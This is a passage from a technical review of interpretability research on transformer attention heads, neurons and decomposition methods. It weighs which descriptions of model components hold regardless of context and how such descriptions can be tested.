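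$$\underbrace{a\,w}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{g(s + a\,w) - g(s)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Direct logit attribution shows which tokens the first term promotes. For a neuron, the direction $w$ is the same in every text. The second term contains $s$, so it can differ between texts even when the component's output is the same. The German neuron's weights correctly show that it promotes common German tokens, but not that later layers depend on it to complete certain German trigrams.

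Projecting a component's output onto the vocabulary leaves out how later layers use that output. This omission is worst in early layers, since most of the model comes after them. For instance, a previous-token head records at each position which token came before, and an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find where to copy from. Projecting the previous-token head's output onto the vocabulary might reveal the previous token, but the model is usually not about to predict that token, so the projection doesn't show what the record is for.

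### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

If a head's job is to carry the instruction "add", its activation should carry that instruction in other prompts as well. This is the main test in Philip Quirke's study, which separates four questions that researchers often treat as one:

1. Does ablating the head damage the task?
2. Can a simple classifier read the task from the head's activation?
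3. After ablation, does restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does moving the activation to a prompt that asks for a different operation make the model perform the original one?

The clock-time prompts in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Ablating the five selected heads did 1.875 nats of damage on these prompts and at most 0.486 on any other family. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring the activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it on the answer repaired 6%. The head was evidently doing something useful while the model processed the prompt.

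Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that required adding a time into a matching prompt that required subtracting one. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same operation, so there was no operation to switch. Even answers in an impossible format became more likely. The activation therefore carried broad information about the prompt it came from, and the experiment gives no evidence that it carried a specific instruction to add.

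Other heads failed the fourth test in different ways:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
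| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | similar to the controls |

A share above 1 means the restoration slightly overshot. According to the appendix, the share for Qwen's L0H0 and Llama's L8H11 results from restoring only the second half of the prompt. Two sets of five Mistral heads passed the first three tests but also failed the fourth.

The closest to a success was a part of Qwen's head L14H15 that responds to ordered choices, such as largest or smallest, across numbers, letters and dates. Strengthening this signal raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222. But it changed no answers on prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and the log-probability could change by a similar amount on prompts that shared only the answer.

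#### What the failures leave open

The full transfer test covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task, although these include every model and every task. Each task has 25 prompts with fixed wording, and the head transfers lack complete confidence intervals. The test also excludes MLP layers and groups of components that act together in ways the selected sets would miss.

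It is also unclear whether the method could have detected a portable instruction. Quirke tested this with a function vector, an activation pattern that researchers extract from worked examples of a task and add to a new prompt. When the prompt left the task open, the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, the vector had no effect. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, and in one of three training runs it stored the operation in a compact form. In that run, the intervention could override the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Neither result shows that the method would detect an instruction in a real model's attention heads when the new prompt contradicts it.

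One explanation for the failures is that the target prompt still contains the instruction to subtract, which every other head can read. A head might carry "add" but be outweighed by the rest of the model. Quirke therefore warns against taking the results as proof that no portable state exists. The results do show that passing the first three tests doesn't establish one. Restoring an activation in its own prompt leaves everything around it unchanged, so it can't show whether the activation means the same thing in another prompt.

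### What the weights can establish

Descriptions based on weights have a better record than their blindness to indirect effects might suggest. Elhelo and Geva, who looked for 20 relations such as country to capital, treat a head's OV circuit as a table of scores between tokens. With $e_s$ for the embedding of token $s$ and $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$, the entry is

$$M_{st} = u_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, e_s$$

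A large value in the table for the token pair $(s, t)$ means that the head promotes $t$ when it copies from a position that contains the plain embedding of $s$. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table has about 2.5 billion entries. They can be computed without running the model on any text, so the choice of text cannot bias them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, scores computed from the weights were good predictors of which heads would promote the related token in a real prompt. When the head could attend only to the relevant word, the correlations for 19 relations averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.44 (famous works and their locations) to 0.95 (copying names). When the head could attend to the whole prompt, the average was 0.72, and the correlation was lower for 13 of the relations. Context therefore made the predictions modestly less accurate on average. However, all of these prompts end with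 the relevant word, and in ordinary text a head can attend to many other things.

Ablation also supports the descriptions. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that implement a relation reduced accuracy on that relation by at least 32% of its original value, while removing random heads reduced it by at most 13%. The scores also generalized to words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and setting, the correlation was about as high as for single tokens, or higher.

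#### Descriptions without a list of relations

Checking heads against a fixed list of functions can only find functions on that list, so Elhelo and Geva also asked GPT-4o to describe heads from their weights. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV circuit lengthens most, relative to their original length, and gave GPT-4o the five tokens that each one promotes. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head turned a unit of time into a longer one, such as "day" into "month". The share of heads with a pattern was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

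This method does not depend on a dataset, but it still selects extreme cases. Thirty tokens are 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and a head may treat the others differently. The low success rate in early layers also fits the objection that these layers write information for later layers in a form that makes little sense as a list of words.

The table's main limitation is that it leaves out the QK circuit. It shows what a head would promote if it attended to "France", but not whether it will attend to it. By the middle of the model, the residual stream at that position also contains much more than the embedding of "France", so the head may copy something that isn't in the table. Even so, it is useful to know what a head would promote. Elhelo and Geva found further functions in every previously named head they checked. They also found 25 heads in GPT-2 Small and 46 in GPT-2 Medium that perform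 operations like those of the known heads but that earlier studies had not reported, perhaps because these heads are active only on tasks those studies didn't use.

### Heads that corpus averages predict

A second defence of general descriptions comes from averages themselves. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) asked how much of a head's output one can predict from its average behaviour on a large corpus. For each pair of common tokens, they measured $\bar A_{st}$, the average attention that the current token $s$ gives to $t$ when $t$ is present. They also measured $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head copies from $t$. Their prediction for a new text, in the simple case where no token occurs twice, is

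$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{\bar A_{st}}{\sum_{t'} \bar A_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_t \hat A_{st}\,\mu_t$$

The sums run over the tokens in that text. The prediction uses only which tokens are present, so shuffling the earlier text doesn't change it. The paper's term "mean field" comes from physics, where it means an average that stands in for many separate interactions.

Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over all the texts with the same current token, then ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by how far these averages departed from the prediction. The ranking therefore measures systematic departures. Three induction heads, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, were among the 20 with the largest departures. Four duplicate-token heads, which attend to copies of the current token, and four previous-token heads ranked near the bottom.

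The result for duplicate-token heads makes sense because the current token is enough to determine which token the head will attend to. An induction head instead attends to whatever token followed the earlier copy of the current token in that text, and a corpus average does not contain that information. The top 20 also included heads that copy names and heads that move information about position, so a large departure does not necessarily indicate an induction head.

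#### Predictable only on average

Previous-token heads need more care. Suppose that "bank" follows "river" in half of a corpus and "the" in the other half. The head copies $v_{\text{river}}$ in the first half and $v_{\text{the}}$ in the second. Its average output is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{river}} + \tfrac{1}{2}v_{\text{the}}$$

An average over a corpus can predict a mixture of attention patterns that the head never produces in any single text. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their method predicts a previous-token head badly in each text, although the errors cancel across texts. The predictions are bad because the head puts nearly all its attention on one position, while the method spreads it over many.

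Yet "attends to the previous token" describes such a head very well in each text. The mean field can't express this rule because it ignores order. An induction head also follows a short, general rule, "find an earlier copy and promote what followed it," but the mean field predicts its output poorly. The ranking therefore measures how much a head's output depends on the particulars of a text, not whether one short description covers the head.

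The researchers' hypothesis about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the text itself, is that the two groups work together. Previous-token heads label every position in the same way, before the model has computed which labels it will need, and induction heads later look up the relevant one. If this is right, a previous-token head does the same job in every text, but ablating it should matter most where a later head uses the label. Its $E(c, x)$ would then vary with context even though its function has a context-free description.

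#### The cost of using averages

The same study measured what a model loses if its attention heads produce only their predicted outputs. The averages came from web text, and the researchers tried them on four kinds of prompt, with 48 to 60 prompts of each kind:

| Prompt | Rise in loss, GPT-2 Small (nats) | Rise in loss, Gemma 2 2B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens that repeat | 9.19 | 14.01 |
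| Five worked examples of a task | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens that don't repeat | −0.82 | 2.00 |

Testing only on web text would greatly understate the damage on prompts with worked examples. On random tokens without repetition, GPT-2 did slightly better with the averages than with its own attention, presumably because the text contained nothing useful.

Very early in training, however, corpus averages describe attention heads almost completely. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, the researchers replaced every head's output at the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of positions, with these averages. Until about step 100, this changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, even though training had already reduced the loss by more than three nats. The effect began to grow at around step 128, increased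 quickly as induction heads formed and continued to grow afterwards.

Adler and colleagues say their results are conditional on the corpora they studied. When they predicted how each token's average representation changes from layer to layer, they found little difference between four collections: two of web pages, one of Wikipedia articles and one of books from before 1919. None was a collection of code, where the averages would be most likely to differ.

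### Should heads have names at all?

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it, and adding a label to an ever-growing dictionary. Adding more labels won't help if each one reflects the task on which someone first studied the head. The dictionary also doesn't show how heads relate to one another, and it allows only one label per head.

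Their alternative is to split a head into rank-one terms with singular value decomposition and describe the strongest terms separately. For each of the top three, an automatic procedure examines text that activates the term's input directions and writes a description of each direction. A second step uses each description to predict which other passages will activate that direction.

In Llama 3.2 1B, one term of head L11H25 matches words about festivals with the names of months, holidays and seasonal events. In a text that mentions Halloween, the head attends from "pumpkin" to the holiday and copies related information. Removing this term weakened that attention. Other terms of the same head concern locating positions, which is unrelated to holidays, so the label "Halloween head" would describe only part of what the head does.

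The descriptions of the holiday directions predicted activating passages with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00, compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Cho and colleagues warn that such scores don't show that a direction is meaningful, because automatic methods can also produce convincing descriptions of random directions. The ablation is better evidence, although it tests only selected cases. Many other directions scored zero. The researchers also concede that a term may have several meanings and that one meaning may be spread over several terms.

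One study represented each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B by the vectors of its strongest QK term, then measured the distances between these vectors for all 130,816 pairs of heads. Heads that were closer together tended to have more similar attention patterns. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, possibly because the same direction may not mean the same thing in different layers.

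The case against giving each head a single name is stronger than the case for using several descriptions instead. Several descriptions can cover several functions, but each still comes from passages that somebody chose to run through the model. A single name can also be harmless if it abbreviates a tested rule. A reader can use the name "copy suppression head" to predict which tokens the head should suppress in a new text, whereas "Halloween head" mainly describes the kind of text someone examined.

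### Which claims need a stated set of inputs?

A claim about a component needs a stated set of inputs if some text could make the claim false. For example, a single text can disprove the claim that a component never does something. A correct calculation from the weights does not need a stated set of inputs, because it holds for any text.

| Claim | What a researcher has to state with it |
|---|---|
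| The OV circuit turns the embedding of "France" into a vector that promotes "Paris" | Nothing about texts |
| Ablating the head on this prompt costs 0.4 nats | The prompt and the replacement value |
| The head can do two different jobs | An example of each, with evidence that no single rule covers both |
| The head is important, or matters more than another head | The texts and the proportions of each kind |
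| The neuron is specific to German | The German texts and the texts used for comparison |
| The head is always dormant on prose | The prose searched, and how much of it |
| The head follows a certain rule in every text | The texts used to test the rule, and how often it failed |

The last claim is a fully context-free description. It can be true, but measurements on a sample of text can support it only for similar text. Evidence from the weights can extend that support to token combinations missing from the sample. McDougall and colleagues used both kinds of evidence for the copy suppression head, which is partly why its description is more convincing than most.

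If a study reports the effect for each kind of text separately, readers can calculate the average for another mixture. With the two invented heads, someone whose text is 80% code would get 0.32 nats for A and 0.05 for B, without running the model again. The calculation fails if the new text belongs to a kind that nobody measured, or if one of the kinds is too broad. "Code" might include Python, where ablating A raises the loss by 0.80 nats, and web pages, where the increase is zero. In a sample with equal amounts of each, the figure for code would still be 0.40, which is wrong for both Python and web pages.

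## Can smaller units be described without reference to context?

Some researchers replace polysemantic neurons and heads with smaller units, each meant to do one thing. A separate training procedure learns these units from the model's activations or weights. If the approach worked fully, one short description of each unit would hold in every text. The units found so far often respond to something more specific than a whole head does, but some still do two jobs, and a unit's effects still depend on what else is active. The alternative is to keep the neuron or head and state when it does each job.

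### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest of these methods is the one behind the estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic. For each layer, Kissane and colleagues joined what the 12 heads had gathered into one long vector $z$. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild $z$ from a few features:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot z + c_i), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

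A unit consists of a detector $w_i$ and a direction $d_i$. The autoencoder does not compute attention, because it receives $z$ after the original heads have moved the information. A researcher can divide $w_i\cdot z$ into contributions from each head and each earlier token, which shows where the information came from but not why the heads attended there.

To measure accuracy, Kissane and colleagues ran the model with $\hat z$ in place of $z$. They scored the result on a scale where 0% is the loss with the vector set to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. The autoencoders for GPT-2 Small scored between 76% and 99%, with an average of 3 to 21 active features per token. They inspected 30 random features in each layer and could interpret 60% to 97% of them. The autoencoder for a layer of Gemma 2B did worse overall, with a score of 75% and 66% of inspected features interpretable, although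 an average of 90 features were active per token.

Researchers tested one feature from a two-layer model especially closely. It fires on a token that came before "board" earlier in the text, such as a second "black" after "blackboard". They wrote a program to find tokens that fit this rule and compared its results with the feature's activations. Strong activations fitted the rule well, but some weak ones did not. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature did not fire. "Board" was an unlikely next token in these cases, often because the text contained a stronger match for a different token. Describing even this narrow unit therefore requires a condition about the rest of the text.

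Joining the heads may produce a feature that fires both when one head detects a shape and when another detects a string of letters, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model that links images and text. The study avoids this problem by restricting each feature to a single head, assuming that the heads already perform different functions. Kissane and colleagues joined the heads deliberately, so that the autoencoder could also find features that several heads produce together.

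### Multitoken transcoders

An autoencoder feature represents what has arrived at a position, but not the route it took. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to capture both with multitoken transcoders. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained them to predict an attention layer's output, or the residual stream after the whole layer, from the stream before it. Leaving out constant terms, the prediction at position $i$ is

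$$\sum_f \left[\sum_j \left(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\,A^h_{ij}\right)\mathrm{ReLU}(e_f\cdot s_j)\right] d_f$$

Each unit $f$ has a detector $e_f$ for the earlier position, an output direction $d_f$ and fixed weights $\lambda_f$ for mixing the attention patterns, which come from the original model's heads. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for one head and 0.3 for another. If those heads give a token 0.9 and 0.2 of their attention, the unit moves its activation from that token with a total weight of 0.69.

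The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 units on an 18-layer model. Many units had easily interpreted attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The induction units drew mainly on heads already known to perform induction. When the researchers restricted each unit to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error, and its units more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. This is evidence that some functions are spread over several heads, though the researchers described their results as preliminary.

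### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the attention layer with a much larger one. Their method, Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each small head reads along one direction $v$ and writes along one direction $o$:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v\cdot s_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\,o$$

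Unlike the other two methods, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. To limit the number of weights, groups of small heads share a QK circuit. In Pythia 160M, Lorsa replaces each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 small ones that use 96 QK circuits, and only the 64 most active heads contribute at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000 that use 256 QK circuits, and 128 heads are active at each token.

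Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Fixing its QK weights to those of the original heads raised this to 12.4%, so learning new attention patterns helped slightly.

To test interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a small Lorsa head from eight passages that strongly activated it. GPT-4o then used the description to predict the head's behaviour on four more such passages and four random ones. They compared the prediction scores with those for autoencoder features in 24 layer-by-layer tests on Pythia. The Lorsa heads scored better in six tests and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

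Some of the small heads resemble known heads, including ones for succession, acronyms and copy suppression. About half of those in Pythia come mainly from one original head, and the rest combine two or more, according to the paper's appendix. (The main text gives a lower figure, with about 25% spread over several heads.)

#### A small unit with several conditions

Even a head that can write in only one direction may need a long description. One Lorsa head in Llama 3.1 8B responds to different numbers depending on the arithmetic operation:

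| Operation | When the head is active |
|---|---|
| Addition | The second number ends in 2 |
| Subtraction | The smaller number ends in 2 |
| Multiplication | The second number is 2 or 12 |
| Division | The second number is 2 |

The description "responds to numbers related to 2" covers all four rows, but it predicts the head's activity less well than the table does. Another head has no clear connection with addition or subtraction, but it responds to 3, 6, 30 and 60 when they are the second number in a multiplication.

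These heads also identify numbers only in combination. For the first number in "36+62=", one active head covers 27 to 43, another covers numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another covers those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three.

### One operation, many units

Luger and colleagues object that each unit in all three methods writes in a single direction, so the methods may divide one operation among many units. For example, a head that continues the days of the week must promote "Tuesday" after "Monday" and "Wednesday" after "Tuesday", which requires a different output for each day. A unit that writes only along $o$ can promote one day more or less strongly, but cannot switch between days. Seven units can reproduce the behaviour, and each may have an accurate description, but none of the descriptions gives the general rule. Even together, the descriptions don't predict what the model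 does with a sequence that no unit covers.

Induction splits into narrower operations. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token by induction, and Lorsa has separate small heads for induction on "you", on surnames and on abbreviations. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural boundary between narrow and broad operations by grouping units that mix the original heads in similar ways. They expected many small groups and a few large ones, but the sizes varied smoothly from small to large.

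The other objection concerns where the units attend. Autoencoders and multitoken transcoders rely on the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. Lorsa's QK circuits are as complex as the original ones, and its performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave these circuits fewer dimensions than an original head has.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to write attention scores as a sum of simple pairs, each with one detector at the current position and one at the earlier position. They struggled to match the original patterns unless nearly as many pairs were active as the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction pairs accounted for almost all of the match they achieved, and adding more brought little improvement. Some pairs were easy to interpret, such as one for syllables that start with C or K.

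Some jobs may have no short description in terms of single directions. If the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has one general job, the right unit for it might be as complex as the head itself, and dividing the head further would hide what it does. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head well, but they don't know how many dimensions the typical unit needs.

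### Has anyone split a polysemantic head?

Luger and colleagues call for replacing a polysemantic head, such as the line-width head, with heads that each perform one function and together reproduce its output. Nobody seems to have published such a replacement by October 2026. In January 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* also described isolating separate functions within a head as an open problem.

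Dividing a head's weights between its jobs is not enough, because the softmax makes the jobs compete for attention. The invented head that links brackets and names can be split into one head for each job. In one context, the current token is ")" and the five earlier tokens include "(" and "Anna". In the original head, "(" scores 6 and takes 99% of the attention, leaving "Anna" with 0.2%. In the new name head, every token scores 0, so "Anna" gets 20%, and the head copies a name when it should do nothing. Adding a sink with a score of 4 reduces the share for "Anna" to 1.7%. Each new head therefore needs its own way of becoming dormant.

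Before they built multitoken transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues tried to imitate a whole layer, which is more ambitious than splitting one head. They trained a wide attention layer to do this, with a penalty that favoured simple heads but allowed them more than one output direction. Some of the new heads seemed to perform induction or link particular pairs of tokens, but the results were messy, and the researchers couldn't resolve the training difficulties.

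### Dividing the weights

Another line of work divides the model's weights instead of imitating its activations. Apollo Research (2025) introduced a method that writes all of a network's weights as a sum of simple parts and aims to use as few of them as possible on any one input. The parts don't have to match neurons or heads. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) simplified this by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one parts, $u_cv_c^{\top}$, where $v_c$ is the direction a part reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to a toy model of induction and found that the parts were active mostly at the positions where induction needs them.

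Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each part and each token, a small trained network estimates a causal importance between 0 and 1. Removing a part with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, should make no difference, even when any combination of other unimportant parts is removed with it. Training searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and penalises them. The final version used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each token.

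The intact model's loss was 2.71 nats, and using only the parts with importance above 0.5 raised it to 3.02. The guarantee about unimportant parts is also incomplete, because a long enough search still found combinations of these parts whose removal made the predictions much worse.

#### Parts of attention heads

Most of the parts in the query and key weights span several heads. In layer 1, one pair of query and key parts makes the model attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part of this pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

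The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks. Together, they direct attention to boundaries further back in the text. The query part is important at 97% of tokens, so its own activity hardly depends on context, but what it helps the model attend to depends on the earlier tokens.

Some parts are still polysemantic. For example, one in the first MLP layer is active on female names and other text about women, but also in various unrelated contexts, some of them scientific. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some parts contribute to two unrelated computations, one when the input matches the reading direction and the other when it points the opposite way, similar to the gated neurons that reverse their output.

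#### Larger models

A later comparison casts doubt on the researchers' claim, in an online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that their method was more or less ready for larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested the method on an MLP matrix from Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model four passages on which one part was active and one passage from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% when they used their own method. The comparison covers only one matrix and relies on a rival team's training runs, so it doesn't show that the earlier method can't work at this scale.

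Cao and colleagues trained the weight parts together with an autoencoder and paired each part with an autoencoder feature that switches it on. They also applied this method to the heads GPT-2 uses in the task about John and Mary. They found a part of head 3.0 that detects repeated names and a part of head 5.5 that performs induction. Both feed into a part of head 8.6 that steers later heads away from the repeated name. This isolates what each head contributes to one task, but a complete split would also need parts for the heads' other jobs.

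### A single meaning is not a constant effect

Dividing a component can give each job its own unit, but a unit may still have different effects in different contexts. For instance, the German neuron clearly detects German, but its effect through later layers depends on the most recent tokens. Smaller units have the same problem because the model combines them in ways that are not simply additive.

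A query part in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, for example, is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". But it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is" or "there seems". This is because a high attention score requires a match at both positions, as in the head that links brackets and names. The model multiplies the query part's value on the verb by a key part's value on the earlier word, which is high for "it" and close to zero for "she". The query part does the same thing after either word, but it changes where the head attends only after "it". An accurate description of when the part is active would therefore not predict when removing it matters.

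"Detects 'it is'" would not be accurate either, because the head often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The effect of a group of parts can also depend on the rest of the model. Given "The princess lost", the intact model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when they act alone. When the researchers kept these six and partially restored the others in the most damaging way they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts promote "her", but they don't suppress the computations that promote other words.

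#### Building the context into the units

Researchers can define narrower units, such as one that detects "is" after "it". The effects of these units should vary less with context, but many more units are needed. Covering every combination of 50 kinds of word and 20 kinds of context takes 1,000 combined detectors, compared with 70 separate ones. The description of a narrow unit also still refers to context, because the context is part of the unit's definition.

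With some methods, how narrow the units are depends partly on how many the researcher allows. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, with between 4,000 and 32,000 units. The number in use grew almost in proportion, partly because larger transcoders replaced broad units with several specialised ones. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether they allowed half or four times as many as in their main experiment. They attribute the difference to the removal test, because if several narrow copies of one part existed, restoring the supposedly unimportant copies would make the combined output too large.

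### Keeping the component and adding conditions

Researchers can instead describe the original component with a list of conditions. For example, they might say that head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small promotes an earlier digit when a numbered label recurs, promotes suitable characters after "pic.twitter.com/", and otherwise adds little. The last clause is the hardest to establish because it covers nearly all text.

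This approach describes a component that exists in the model, so a researcher can ablate it exactly, whereas a learned replacement leaves an error that may contain something important. But when several heads share a job, the description of any one head doesn't show it clearly. A list of conditions can also grow until it only records the examples someone has seen.

Testing the description on unseen text would guard against this:

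1. State each condition so that someone can check it from the text, or from earlier activations, without looking at the component.
2. Fix the list before choosing the test passages.
3. Use ordinary text from several sources, including many passages where the component should be inactive.
4. Predict the component's activity at every token and count both false alarms and missed cases.
5. Ablate the component where the description predicts a large effect and where it predicts none, and compare the results.
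6. Check that each added condition improves the predictions on new text.

The test of the "board" feature covers much of the fourth step. For attention heads, Luger and colleagues suggest that a language model could compare a written description with every example in a dataset.

The choice of test passages can greatly change the score. Suppose a head is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a description predicts activity on 900 tokens, 810 of them correctly. The description then covers 81% of the active tokens, and 90% of its positive predictions are right. If the test instead uses 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the same description should give about 81 correct positives and only 0.1 false alarms, so nearly all its positive predictions would seem right.

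A description's error rate also depends on the mixture of cases in the test. The description "links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999" is wrong for 13 of those 1,000 years, because the line-width head stops attending strongly after 1986. Its error rate would be 1.3% on a list that gives every year once, but 30% on news articles where the years 1987 to 1999 make up 30% of the mentions of years in that range. A test should therefore report errors separately for each condition and each kind of text.
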